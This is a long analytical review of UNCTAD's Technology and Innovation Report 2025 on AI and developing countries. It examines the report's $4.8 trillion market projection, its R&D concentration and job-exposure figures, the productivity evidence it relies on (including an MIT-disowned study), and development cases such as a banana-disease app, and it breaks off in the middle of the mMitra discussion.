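# UNCTAD's Technology and Innovation Report 2025, "Inclusive Artificial Intelligence for Development"

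## What the report is, who produced it and how it is organised

The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, by Wai Kit (Jackie) Si Tou and Antonio Vezzani (2025), is a 168-page study of what artificial intelligence (AI) means for developing countries. UN Trade and Development published it in April 2025 under the subtitle *Inclusive Artificial Intelligence for Development*. This United Nations body, whose full name is the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), was founded in 1964 and is based in Geneva. According to its page for the *Trade and Development Board, 73rd session* (2026), its job is to help developing countries benefit more fairly from the world economy through data and analysis, consensus-building and technical assistance. Its member states hold a conference every four years, and the Trade and Development Board governs it between conferences.

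UNCTAD's Technology and Innovation Policy Research Section writes the Technology and Innovation Reports. For each edition, its staff choose a question in science and technology that matters to developing countries, study it and advise governments on it. The section also reviews individual countries' innovation policies, so its natural readers are ministry officials. The 2018 edition, *Harnessing Frontier Technologies for Sustainable Development*, covered new technologies in general. The next two focused on inequality (*Catching Technological Waves*, 2021) and green technology (*Opening Green Windows*, 2023). The 2025 edition concentrates on AI but also updates the market figures for the 17 technologies in the 2023 edition.

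### Authors, reviewers and the foreword

Si Tou and Vezzani are economic affairs officers in the research section. Angel González Sanz, who heads UNCTAD's branch for technology, innovation and knowledge development, supervised them. Kenny Shui and Alex Mak of Our Hong Kong Foundation, a think tank, provided what the acknowledgements call "substantive inputs". Staff of the UN's telecommunication and labour agencies also contributed.

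Sixteen outside experts commented on the report at consultations and peer-review meetings, and two more sent written comments. About half of the sixteen came from universities, including Oxford, Aalborg and Umeå. Others worked for UN bodies such as the World Intellectual Property Organization, the European Commission or the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Kevin Kohler came from the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank, and Hiwot Tesfaye came from Microsoft.

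Microsoft was represented on the review panel, though Si Tou and Vezzani name it among the giants whose dominance worries them. The acknowledgements don't show what any reviewer changed, but the passages on market power are fairly blunt, so there is little reason to suspect that the company softened them. The panel's geography is more awkward, because the report complains that developing countries have too little say over AI. Going by the affiliations, only one reviewer, Juana Rosa Kuramoto Huamán of Peru's Technological Institute of Production, was at an institution in a developing country.

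Rebeca Grynspan, UNCTAD's Secretary-General, signed the foreword. Her main argument is that technological progress brings growth but does not by itself bring a fair distribution of income or broad human development. She appeals to history but gives no examples. In the first chapter, Si Tou and Vezzani explain how this can happen. They argue that a few very large firms control the newest technologies, and that these firms' commercial motives do not always match the public interest. They cite research, including work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, suggesting that firms tend to aim AI at replacing labour rather than making workers more capable. They add that many developing countries compete on low wages, an advantage that shrinks when a machine can do the work.

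This worry is coherent so far, but the hopeful half of the argument also depends on governments being able to change the direction in which firms take the technology. Grynspan clearly believes they can. "Technology is not destiny – it is a choice", she told a UN commission days after the release, in a speech that UNCTAD posted as *Comisión de Ciencia y Tecnología para el Desarrollo, 28º período de sesiones*. But a small country that hosts none of the leading firms has very little influence over them, which is presumably why her foreword moves so quickly from the problem of distribution to international cooperation.

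Grynspan still holds the title of UNCTAD Secretary-General, but she is on leave while she stands for Secretary-General of the United Nations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidate Series* (2026) describes her as on leave on 28 October 2026, and its host said she had stepped back to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest. Her deputy, Pedro Manuel Moreno, was acting head from 1 April to 30 September 2026, according to UNCTAD's speaker page *Mr. Pedro Manuel Moreno*. Her candidacy is unresolved. She led the Security Council's straw poll of 30 November with 11 votes of encouragement and four against, but two of the four came from permanent members, who can veto a candidate, as ABC News reported in *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

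### Release and launch

Sources give two release dates for the report, 3 April and 7 April 2025. According to UN Geneva's *UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) Press Conference* (2025), Grynspan and González Sanz presented it to journalists on Thursday 3 April, under an embargo until 14:30. The UN news story *AI's $4.8 trillion future* (UN Geneva, 2025) also gives Thursday as the release day. But UNCTAD's press release and its event page, *Launch of the Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), give 7 April, and the trade outlet ActuIA (2025) reported an official launch that day.

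UNCTAD probably published the report on 3 April and held the formal launch on 7 April. Reporters evidently had the text of the press release before the date it carries, because an Agence France-Presse (AFP) story about the UN's 3 April announcement quotes several sentences from it word for word. The Malaysian newspaper The Star ran that story as *UN: AI could impact 40% of jobs worldwide*. On Monday 7 April, Grynspan said that the report "came out last week".

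The occasion for the launch was the opening day of the 28th session of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, the UN's focal point for its subject, whose secretariat UNCTAD has hosted since 1993. The presentation is on UNCTAD's programme for the *Commission on Science and Technology for Development twenty-eighth session* (2025), in the morning's ministerial segment, and UNCTAD's *Summary of the discussions* (2025) confirms that Grynspan gave it. She set out five urgent actions:

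- invest in readiness for AI
- build global governance that includes all voices
- overcome AI monopolies
- hold the technology industry accountable
- strengthen international cooperation

The item on monopolies is sharper than anything among the recommendations in the press release, which have no counterpart to it.

That afternoon the authors held a one-hour side event. The agenda for UNCTAD's *28th CSTD side event* (2025) lists a welcome by Vezzani, a ten-minute presentation of the report by Si Tou, and a panel that included the commission's chairman and a Microsoft director for UN affairs. UNCTAD's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 28th session* (2025) reports 359 participants at the session, 206 of them delegates, from 97 countries and states. Grynspan also told the session that more people had read the report in its first 24 hours than had ever read UNCTAD's previous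 flagship report, but she gave neither number.

### The five chapters

Si Tou and Vezzani start with the companies and countries leading the field, then cover firms and their workers, the resources a national government has, what it can do, and what governments would have to do together. Readers who want only the argument can find it in UNCTAD's separate overview of the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), which has the same five parts and ends each with a page of policy advice.

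Chapter I, "AI at the technology frontier", is the survey. Its unit is the frontier technology, which the authors define, following UNCTAD's work of 2018, as an advanced or emerging technology with strong potential to transform economies and to open new opportunities for development, sustainability and governance. They track 17 of these in three groups:

- *Industry 4.0*, the digital group: AI, the Internet of things (networks of connected devices), big data, blockchain, 5G, 3D printing, robotics and drones.
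- *Green technologies*: solar photovoltaics, concentrated solar power, biofuels, biogas and biomass, wind energy, green hydrogen and electric vehicles.
- *Other*: nanotechnology and gene editing.

"Frontier technologies" is a loose category. Wind turbines and solar panels have been on sale for decades, so "frontier" here is closer to "growing fast and likely to matter" than to "new". The report acknowledges that the technologies overlap and that their markets are hard to separate. After the market figures, the chapter covers the concentration of research and patents, a short history of AI, and what the report calls the AI divide, the gap between countries in computing power, investment, service providers and research.

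It is also where they introduce the idea that holds the other chapters together. Progress in AI, on their account, depends on three "leverage points":

- **Infrastructure** starts with electricity and an internet connection and extends to the computing power and servers that process data and run AI models.
- **Data** are the material on which developers train, validate and test algorithms. UNCTAD adds that they should be of high quality, diverse and unbiased.
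- **Skills** run from basic data literacy to the expertise needed to develop algorithms, and include the knowledge of a field, such as farming or medicine, without which the algorithms have nothing useful to do.

UNCTAD uses the word "leverage" because it expects gains in computing power, data or skills to multiply gains in the other two. More computing power makes it possible to store and process more complex data, good data show where computing power is best used, and skilled people write algorithms that get more out of both. The report draws a comparison with the spread of electricity, which had to wait for national grids, and of the Internet, which needed fibre-optic cables across continents and ocean beds. It puts less emphasis on the difficulty this creates for a country short of all three. Such a country gets little from fixing only one, since a data centre without engineers or usable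 local data will mostly serve somebody else. Finance is not one of the three, although they all cost a great deal, but it is a separate component of the country index in chapter III.

Chapter II, "Leveraging AI for productivity and workers' empowerment", reviews studies of whether firms that use AI become more productive, and estimates of how many jobs AI could change. It also describes cases from agriculture, manufacturing and health care in developing countries, including pest control and portable X-ray machines. Its lessons are to fit AI to existing digital infrastructure, find new sources of data, make the tools easy to use and form partnerships. The first three apply the report's leverage points of infrastructure, data and skills to individual projects, with easy-to-use tools addressing the skills problem where retraining everyone is not an option.

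Chapter III, "Preparing to seize AI opportunities", compares countries. It contains UNCTAD's ranking of countries by readiness for frontier technologies, followed by a closer assessment of their readiness for AI alone, which takes infrastructure, data and skills in turn. For each of these, the assessment covers both adoption, the capacity to use or adapt AI that others have made, and development, the capacity to create new systems. At 40 pages, including its annex of rankings, this is the longest chapter.

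Chapter IV, "Designing national policies for AI", covers what national governments should do. It first describes the revival of industrial policy and the broad approaches of China, the European Union and the United States, then groups its examples under the same three headings. Brazil's connectivity programme and Japan's high-performance computing come under infrastructure, Chile's Data Observatory under data, and Ghana's computing curriculum for junior high schools under skills. The range is useful because a reader in a poor country can find a precedent that did not require spending on the scale of the United States.

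The last chapter, "Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI", covers issues that Si Tou and Vezzani think no government can manage alone, because firms can copy and use AI services almost anywhere. They review existing international initiatives and propose that companies publicly disclose how their large AI systems work and what effects they have. They then return to infrastructure, data and skills, this time at the global level. They propose shared digital facilities for infrastructure, open innovation (open data and open-source software) for data, and joint training and research for skills, especially among developing countries.

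### The headline claims and their afterlife

Very little of that structure reached the public, which met the report as a handful of numbers. UNCTAD's press release, *AI's $4.8 trillion future* (2025), has five claims at its head, and two more about large companies in the text below:

- The AI market will reach $4.8 trillion by 2033, roughly the size of Germany's economy, with highly concentrated benefits.
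- AI will affect up to 40 per cent of jobs worldwide.
- Less than a third of developing countries have AI strategies.
- 118 countries lack representation in AI governance.
- Developing economies must invest in infrastructure, data and skills.
- Just 100 firms, mainly in the United States and China, account for 40 per cent of corporate research and development spending.
- Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft are each worth around $3 trillion, rivalling the gross domestic product (GDP) of Africa.

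The UN's news story and AFP picked out nearly the same figures from the report. Both included the market projection, the jobs figure, the 100 firms and the 118 countries, and both left out the count of national strategies and the comparison with Africa. ActuIA also led with the market and the jobs. AFP changed 40 per cent of jobs to "nearly half" and listed the Internet as a frontier technology, where UNCTAD lists the Internet of things.

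UNCTAD itself later made a different selection from the report. In October 2025 its member states met in Geneva for UNCTAD16, the sixteenth of their four-yearly conferences. In her *UNCTAD16 ministerial roundtable* statement, Grynspan (2025) cited the report as evidence that divides were widening. She kept the points about the 100 firms and the 118 countries, and included the two claims that the news stories had left out. She gave the market projection as a multiple, 25-fold growth in ten years. She omitted the jobs figure, which The Star had put in its headline, and it is also absent from UNCTAD's account of the day, *From divides to dialogue* (2025).

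Grynspan's wording was looser than Si Tou and Vezzani's. She spoke of growth in the AI market as "adding trillions to world GDP", but they measure revenue from sales, not GDP. She also put the value of the largest companies above Africa's GDP. Si Tou and Vezzani had written "close to", and had warned in a footnote that a company's market value is a stock while GDP is a yearly flow. The press release had already omitted the footnote.

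At the roundtable, Grynspan gave more prominence to the report's most concrete proposal, a shared facility for AI infrastructure. She presented it as something UNCTAD was now proposing, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory where countries pool equipment that few could afford alone. UNCTAD used the same $4.8 trillion figure again in 2026, in its opening speech to the *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 29th session*, which described it as an economy larger than Japan's.

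## How the $4.8 trillion projection and the concentration figures were produced

In the report's best-known projection, worldwide sales of AI products and services grow from $189 billion in 2023 to about $4.8 trillion in 2033. Si Tou and Vezzani present it as part of a larger estimate for all 17 frontier technologies, whose combined sales grow from $2.5 trillion to $16.4 trillion over the same period. AI's share of the total rises from 7 to 29 per cent, according to UNCTAD's *AI market projected to hit $4.8 trillion by 2033* (2025), and AI accounts for about a third of the growth. The Internet of things market is projected to reach $3.1 trillion in 2033.

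### The method and its arithmetic

UNCTAD took its AI growth rate from an online forecast to 2030 by the market-research firm Facts and Factors rather than modelling the market itself. In Annex I, Si Tou and Vezzani list one online source for each of 17 technologies. The sources come from 11 publishers and cover different periods, so Si Tou and Vezzani projected each market from 2023 to 2033 using its source's compound annual growth rate (CAGR), the constant yearly rate that links a first value to a last one. They give no high or low estimates.

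The annex does not give the rate for AI, but it follows from the two end points:

(4,800 ÷ 189)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 0.38

The projection implies that the market grows by about 38 per cent a year, doubling roughly every two years. On that path it reaches about $1.8 trillion in 2030, when the Facts and Factors forecast ends. The other $3 trillion, over 60 per cent of the 2033 total, comes in the three years that UNCTAD added. Any constant growth rate puts most of the increase at the end, but this means that most of the $4.8 trillion depends on the assumption that the market will keep its pace after 2030, although growth usually slows as markets get bigger.

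Small changes in the growth rate also make a large difference over ten years. MarketsandMarkets' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Market* (2024) gives a rate of 35.7 per cent a year, which would take UNCTAD's $189 billion to $4.0 trillion. The 21.6 per cent in Fortune Business Insights' *Artificial Intelligence Market Size, Share & Growth Analysis* (2023) would take it to only $1.3 trillion. This gap exaggerates the disagreement, because Fortune Business Insights starts from a much bigger market, $428 billion in 2022, and its own forecast reaches $3.6 trillion if extended to 2033. A market that already includes more things as AI has less room to grow, so it makes little sense to apply one firm's rate to another's starting size.

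The total for all 17 technologies is even less reliable. Si Tou and Vezzani warn that it may include some double counting because the technologies overlap. A factory robot that runs on AI software could count under both robotics and AI. Much of their first chapter is about AI spreading into the other technologies, so the overlap should grow over the decade. AI's 29 per cent share is therefore probably less reliable than the figure for its growth.

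### Other firms' forecasts

Three of the publishers that UNCTAD used for other technologies also forecast AI. If Si Tou and Vezzani had used MarketsandMarkets, their source for electric vehicles, the same method would have given about $3.3 trillion. Fortune Business Insights, their source for concentrated solar power, would have given about $3.6 trillion. Grand View Research, their source for gene editing, would have left the $4.8 trillion projection nearly unchanged. Its *Artificial Intelligence Market to Grow at 36.6% CAGR* (2025) forecasts $1.8 trillion in 2030, almost exactly on UNCTAD's path, and a release on Newsfile gives a starting size similar to UNCTAD's, $197 billion in 2023.

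Forecasts other than those three vary much more. Market Glass' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* projects only $531 billion in 2030, while Stratistics MRC's *Artificial Intelligence Market Forecasts to 2030* projects $2.1 trillion and 360iResearch's *Artificial Intelligence Market by Component* projects $2.4 trillion.

Some of this spread comes from what each firm counts. ABI Research's *AI statistics* (2024) covers only software and gives far lower figures, $35 billion for 2023 and $238 billion for 2030. Fortune Business Insights counts hardware, software and services. MarketsandMarkets also counts hardware and software, but its figure for 2024 is only half of Fortune Business Insights' figure for 2022. Much of that difference probably comes from how the firms treat products that are only partly AI. If a company adds an AI assistant to its accounting program, an analyst could count the whole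 subscription, the extra charge for the assistant, or nothing.

The firms have also revised their estimates for 2024. 360iResearch first estimated that year's market at $426 billion. A later edition, *Artificial Intelligence Market by Component, Technology, End-Use, Deployment Model, Organization Size* (2025), gives $216 billion for 2024 and lowers the 2030 forecast by two thirds, to $820 billion. ABI Research raised its figure for AI software sales in 2024 from about $45 billion, implied by its first forecast, to $122 billion in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Software Market Size* (2025).

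The table below carries each general forecast on to 2033 at its own growth rate, as UNCTAD did.

| Forecast | Starting size | Yearly growth | Size in 2030 | Size in 2033 at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Glass | $89 billion (2023) | 29.1% | $531 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| 360iResearch, 2025 edition | $216 billion (2024) | 24.9% | $820 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| MarketsandMarkets | $215 billion (2024) | 35.7% | $1.3 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
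| Fortune Business Insights | $428 billion (2022) | 21.6% | $2.0 trillion | $3.6 trillion |
| Stratistics MRC | $665 billion (2024) | 21.0% | $2.1 trillion | $3.7 trillion |
| Grand View Research | $197 billion (2023) | 36.6% | $1.8 trillion | $4.6 trillion |
| Si Tou and Vezzani | $189 billion (2023) | 38% | $1.8 trillion | $4.8 trillion |
| 360iResearch, earlier edition | $323 billion (2023) | 33.4% | $2.4 trillion | $5.8 trillion |

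UNCTAD's figure is near the top of this range. The bigger problem is that Si Tou and Vezzani do not list which products they count as AI, so readers cannot tell which of these rather different markets is projected to reach $4.8 trillion.

### The comparison with Germany

UNCTAD's press release compares the projected $4.8 trillion market with Germany's economy. Both are yearly sums in dollars, but market size counts every sale in full, while GDP counts only value added, which is what each business produces minus the goods and services it uses up in producing it.

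Suppose a cloud company sells $10 billion of computing time to an AI developer, which sells $15 billion of access to its model to a software company, which sells $20 billion of subscriptions to the public. Their combined revenue is $45 billion, but their value added is at most $20 billion. The combined sales of Germany's companies are likewise well above Germany's GDP, so comparing AI sales with those sales instead of GDP would make AI look a good deal smaller. The press release also compares sales in 2033 with the size of an economy today.

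Si Tou and Vezzani do not compare AI with Germany in their first chapter, but they are not entirely careful to distinguish revenue from contribution to the economy. They measure revenue, yet write that the Internet of things "could contribute $3.1 trillion to the global economy". Revenue also excludes the productivity gains of AI's users, which are likely to matter more than sellers' revenue to a developing country that mostly buys AI.

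### AI spending in 2025 and 2026

The best-known count of actual AI spending, by the technology research firm Gartner (2026), puts the worldwide total at $1.76 trillion in 2025, about five times what UNCTAD's projection implies for that year. Gartner forecasts $2.60 trillion for 2026 and $3.49 trillion for 2027. If spending grew at the same rate in 2028 as in 2027, it would reach about $4.7 trillion, close to the $4.8 trillion that UNCTAD projects for 2033.

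Gartner counts much more than the projection covers, so its total does not mean the projection is about to come true early. Infrastructure, which includes devices as well as servers, processors and networks, makes up 55 per cent of Gartner's 2026 total. In an earlier forecast, Gartner (2025) attributed much of the expected growth to AI built into products such as smartphones and PCs, whose buyers may not have wanted AI. The total also appears to include both a cloud company's purchase of AI servers and its customers' payments for using them, which is double counting.

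Without infrastructure and services, the market consists of software, security, models, platforms and data, and its size is close to UNCTAD's projected path.

| Billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNCTAD's path at 38% a year | 361 | 499 | 689 |
| Gartner, all AI spending | 1,765 | 2,596 | 3,493 |
| Gartner, without infrastructure and services | 353 | 579 | 844 |
| Gartner, AI models only | 15 | 33 | 59 |

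The match may be a coincidence, as Facts and Factors could have included hardware and services and arrived at a lower figure. But on Gartner's numbers, even the narrow market grows by 64 per cent in 2026, well above the 38 per cent that UNCTAD's projection requires. So far, the projection looks more likely to be too low than too high, at least up to 2027.

Gartner's models category is the closest to what AI developers such as OpenAI sell, and it makes up only about 1 per cent of the total. It does not match those companies' revenue, because any income from chat subscriptions or coding tools probably belongs under software.

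John-David Lovelock, an analyst at Gartner, attributes most of the spending so far to technology companies and hyperscalers (the largest cloud providers), and says that other businesses "have yet to really flex their spending potential". The technology companies are building ahead of demand. If their customers don't increase their own spending, infrastructure spending could fall long before 2033, and the high totals of 2025 and 2026 would be a poor guide to the years after 2027.

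An older forecast in the report is more clearly out of date. Si Tou and Vezzani cite a 2023 estimate by the investment bank Goldman Sachs that yearly AI investment would double between 2022 and 2025, to $200 billion. Gartner's infrastructure figure for 2025 is $976 billion. The two definitions differ, and phones and PCs inflate Gartner's figure, but so large a gap suggests that investment far exceeded the bank's forecast.

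### What the 40 per cent is a share of

UNCTAD attributes 40 per cent of corporate research and development (R&D) to 100 companies, a figure that covers all business research, not only AI. UNCTAD's news story mistakenly called it 40 per cent of "global AI research and development". According to Si Tou and Vezzani, software and computer services, the industry that develops most AI, made up only about a quarter of the 100 companies' R&D spending in 2022, and pharmaceuticals and biotechnology made up nearly as much. AI research may well be more concentrated than business research in general, but this figure doesn't show whether it is.

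The 40 per cent figure comes from a yearly ranking of companies by research spending that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre publishes. In the body of their chapter, Si Tou and Vezzani appear to use it as a share of what the 2,500 ranked companies spent, but in the summary they use it as a share of all business research in the world. In the ranking itself, *The 2023 EU Industrial R&D Investment Scoreboard* (Nindl, Confraria and colleagues, 2023), just 50 companies made 40 per cent of the 2,500 companies' investment of €1.25 trillion.

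Both of the report's versions can still be true. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Industrial R&D investment hits record figures* (2023), the 2,500 companies account for about 86 per cent of the world's business-funded research, so the top 50 account for about 34 per cent (0.40 × 0.86). The top 100 would reach 40 per cent if the companies ranked 51 to 100 spent about €1.6 billion each, which is very likely given that the top 50 average €10 billion each. The summary's wording is sound, and the body's wording, if anything, understates the concentration.

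American companies account for about half of the top 100's research spending, and Chinese companies for 13 per cent, up from 2 per cent ten years earlier. No other developing country has a company in the top 100. Across all 2,500 companies, the American share of research spending is 42 per cent and the Chinese share is 18 per cent, according to the Joint Research Centre.

Concentration changed little in 2023, when the top 50 again made 40.1 per cent of the ranked companies' investment, according to the Joint Research Centre's *EU companies lead global R&D investment growth, breaking decade-long trend* (2024). But the latest edition, the European Commission's *2025 Industrial Research & Development Investment Scoreboard*, describes research spending in 2024 as increasingly concentrated and attributes this largely to Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple. Amazon alone spent €65 billion,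 according to a Turkish briefing by Topyildiz on the same ranking, which has 25 American and five Chinese companies in its top 50. Amazon and the other four leading companies are all major investors in AI, so the 40 per cent figure is becoming a somewhat better guide to AI than it was in 2022.

### Patents, investment and computing power

The report uses several other measures for AI itself, all from 2023 or 2024. China and the United States together produced about 60 per cent of AI patents and a third of AI publications between 2000 and 2023. Their share of patents across all 17 technologies was about two thirds.

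Si Tou and Vezzani obtained the AI counts by searching two databases for "ai" or "artificial intelligence" in titles and summaries, and for patents also in the legal claims. This method is crude because it includes articles on livestock that use "AI" to mean artificial insemination and misses patents that refer only to neural networks. It also gives a trivial patent the same weight as an important one.

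The report measures specialisation by dividing a country's share of patents in one technology by its share of patents in all frontier technologies, so a value above 1 indicates a speciality. In AI, the United States has 1.2 and India 1.7, but China has only 0.8. China files many AI patents mainly because it files many patents of every kind.

Private investment is much more lopsided. The United States had $67 billion in 2023, or 70 per cent of the world total, against $7.8 billion for China in second place and $1.4 billion for India in tenth. Si Tou and Vezzani took these figures from Stanford University's AI Index. They leave out government money, which is a serious omission for China, but including it would hardly raise the figures for most other developing countries.

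The supercomputer figures come from the June 2024 edition of the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest machines. About a third of the 500 were in the United States, and they provided more than half of the total computing performance. China had 80, which together had less than a tenth of the American performance. The ranking includes only machines whose owners submit a result on a standard mathematical test, so it misses many of the private data centres where companies train AI. The report also cites an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models has multiplied by 2.4 every year since 2016.

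Market capitalisation, which the report uses to compare Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft with the whole of Africa, is the weakest of these measures. It is the total price of a company's shares, so it mostly reflects the profits investors expect. Nvidia's market capitalisation more than tripled in 2023, to $1.2 trillion, and nearly tripled again in 2024. Its hold on the AI chip market was certainly growing, but a large part of the rise came from investors revising their view of what that hold was worth.

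## AI as a general-purpose technology, and what that means for work in developing countries

Sales figures mostly leave out what AI does for its users. To think about this, Si Tou and Vezzani borrow an idea from economic history and treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy and changes how other industries work, as electricity did. Such technologies tend to have large effects, most of which come late.

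### Three tests and the electric motor

In 1995, the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg proposed three defining features of a general-purpose technology: it has uses in many industries, it keeps improving, and it leads to further inventions in the industries that adopt it.

AI most clearly meets the second test. A chart in the report shows AI overtaking people at recognising handwriting, speech and images, and then at reading comprehension and language understanding. The case for wide use is more about potential. Si Tou and Vezzani write that AI may affect around half of all jobs (40 per cent in their next chapter), but acknowledge that many companies have yet to use it on a significant scale. For the third test, they point to combinations with other technologies, such as self-flying drones and AI tools that help design objects for 3D printing. They add that AI is changing research, though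 they are unsure whether it can reverse the trend of new ideas becoming harder to find.

Si Tou and Vezzani use the electric motor as their example of delay. Factories that installed motors saved on energy at first, but the larger gains came only when owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around them, for instance by giving each machine its own motor instead of connecting all the machines to a shaft driven by one engine. They expect AI to follow the same course, because firms have to acquire it, build up the computing power, data and skills to use it, and find out what it is good for. Another reason is that the people who could invent complementary products work in many different industries, and nobody coordinates them.

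In the overview, however, Si Tou and Vezzani write that AI can make decisions and come up with ideas by itself, which no earlier technology could do. This complicates the comparison with the electric motor, which could not help anyone redesign a factory. If AI can, some of the invention that once took decades could go much faster, and the motor would be a poor guide to timing. They use the claim to question whether technology is neutral, but don't consider how it would affect their timetable. Some delays would remain, since a village would still need electricity and managers would still have to agree to change how they work.

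### What the 40 per cent figure counts

The figure of 40 per cent of jobs in UNCTAD's press release comes from *Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2024), by Cazzaniga and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The figure measures exposure, which is how much AI could do or change the tasks in a job. An exposed worker may lose the job, do it better with AI's help, or notice little difference if the employer does not buy the software. Si Tou and Vezzani also cite a study of seven rich countries in which most employers using AI reported higher productivity but no overall effect on employment.

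The figure of 40 per cent of jobs exposed to AI is a world average, not a maximum as the press release's "up to 40 per cent" suggests. In advanced economies the share is 60 per cent. The report's chart splits each country group's exposure into automation and augmentation. It also shows estimates by Gmyrek and colleagues that cover only generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code.

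| Share of jobs exposed | Automation, all AI | Augmentation, all AI | Automation, generative AI | Augmentation, generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced or high-income | 33% | 27% | 5.5% | 13.2% |
| Emerging or middle-income | 24% | 16% | 1.8% | 13.7% |
| Low-income | 18% | 8% | 0.4% | 11.4% |

The IMF estimates that more jobs face automation than augmentation in every group of countries, whereas the estimates for generative AI show the reverse. In low-income countries, the share of jobs facing automation is 18 per cent in the IMF's estimates and 0.4 per cent in those for generative AI. Generative AI is only one kind of AI, but that can hardly explain so large a gap, so the two teams probably draw the line between automation and augmentation in different places. They also group countries differently, and the IMF's estimates cover 125 countries while those for generative AI cover 59.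 Si Tou and Vezzani print the two sets side by side and write that they give a similar picture. The two sets do rank countries similarly, but they differ much more on what would happen to workers.

The generative AI figures look encouraging for poor countries, but the improvements to jobs are only potential. According to a study cited in the report, nearly half of the Latin American jobs that could benefit from augmentation face digital barriers. Women there are also more likely than men to hold jobs open to automation, at up to twice the rate.

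### What AI has done for productivity so far

The best evidence on individual workers comes from customer service. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that gave its agents a GPT-based chat assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who already had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 per cent more problems an hour. New and less skilled agents gained most, and the best hardly gained at all. The improvement lasted through software outages, so the agents had apparently learned from the assistant's suggestions.

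Some of these agents worked in the Philippines, which makes the study more relevant to developing countries than most of the others. The other three studies in the report's table are experiments on particular tasks. With AI, consultants completed 12 per cent more tasks in a given time, professionals finished writing tasks 37 per cent faster, and freelance programmers finished a programming task 56 per cent faster.

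Results for whole firms are weaker. Si Tou and Vezzani write that AI knowledge raised productivity by 6.7 per cent in a study of large firms from several countries, but the margin of error in their annex includes zero. In South Korea, the average firm using AI had no measurable productivity gain, while firms with several plants gained about 15 per cent. The main text should include the annex's warning that most of these studies can't separate the effect of AI from the fact that productive firms are more likely to adopt it.

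Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity across whole economies differ by a factor of ten or more. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add between 1 and 2 per cent a year to productivity in advanced economies such as the United States and Japan over ten to twenty years, and between 0.7 and 1.3 per cent in most emerging ones. Daron Acemoglu expects less than 0.1 per cent a year in the United States over ten years. After a decade, productivity in advanced economies would be 10 to 22 per cent higher under the Goldman Sachs forecast, while Acemoglu's implies a gain of at most 1 per cent in the United States.

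Both camps can accept the same experiments, because the total also depends on how much of the economy's work AI reaches:

gain ≈ share of all work affected × saving on that work

If AI saves 14 per cent on 7 per cent of all work, the economy gains about 1 per cent, or 0.1 per cent a year for ten years. If it saves 37 per cent on 40 per cent of all work, the gain is about 15 per cent, or 1.4 per cent a year. These calculations are illustrations rather than either side's model, but they show why a large gain in a call centre is weak evidence of a large gain across the economy. Acemoglu also expects some new uses of AI, such as cyberattacks and manipulation, to do harm, so welfare could rise by less than productivity.

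### A study that MIT disowned

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) says the data in one of the report's productivity studies cannot be trusted. Si Tou and Vezzani cite the study, a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an MIT doctoral student, for the finding that AI helped leading materials scientists far more than weaker ones. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the paper described an AI tool at an American company with over 1,000 researchers and claimed that teams using it discovered 44 per cent more materials.

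MIT disavowed the paper on 16 May 2025. *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research, and that it had asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor, whom the paper thanks in a footnote, had reported their concerns, and they asked people to stop relying on the paper's findings.

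UNCTAD published its report about six weeks before this statement, and MIT's review had been confidential, so Si Tou and Vezzani had no obvious way of knowing. The European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service also cited the paper, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

The Technology and Innovation Report 2025 concludes that it isn't clear whether AI narrows or widens the gap between workers, and it contrasts this paper with the customer service study to show why. Without this paper, the report's detailed evidence leans towards AI narrowing the gap. But that evidence comes largely from a call centre, where a novice can copy good answers, and it would be rash to assume that AI would also narrow the gap in laboratories.

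### The banana app

Si Tou and Vezzani warn that their cases from developing countries are often small or still pilots. One larger case is from Tajikistan, where health workers used 15 portable X-ray machines with AI to screen 120,000 people for tuberculosis in 2023. Tumaini, a phone app for banana growers, is closer to the small or pilot projects they describe.

A farmer photographs part of a plant, and the app compares the picture with patterns learned from labelled photographs of healthy and infected plants. It identifies the likely problem and recommends treatment. The app covers five diseases and one pest. It can work offline, though this makes it somewhat less accurate.

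Si Tou and Vezzani put the Tumaini app's accuracy above 90 per cent, comparable to a trained expert, citing Selvaraj, Vergara and colleagues (2019), *AI-powered banana diseases and pest detection*. The app's developer, the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, reports success rates of 70 to 99 per cent on its *Tumaini App* page, depending on the disease and the part of the plant.

An app that identifies plant disease with 90 per cent accuracy can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 plants in 100 have a disease, and the app correctly classifies 90 per cent of both the sick and the healthy plants. It finds 9 of the 10 sick plants but also flags 9 of the 90 healthy ones, so half of its alarms are false. The share will be lower if a farmer photographs only suspicious plants, but a false alarm could still mean paying for unnecessary treatment or destroying a healthy plant.

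The app's reach is modest. The report gives over 10,000 downloads in 15 countries, an average of fewer than 700 per country. An undated CGIAR record, *3000 farmers globally can more easily assess the health status*, gives a lower figure of 3,000 farmers. Neither figure shows whether farmers harvested more bananas.

### The maternal health calls

mMitra has much better evidence behind it, though the report misstates some of it. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, runs this free service, which sends recorded health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening. Staff can ring some of them to win them back, but there are far too many to ring them all, so ARMMAN worked with Google researchers on a model to choose whom to call. Si Tou and Vezzani write that about 40 per cent of enrolled women eventually drop out, and that engagement rose by 30 per cent after the model arrived.

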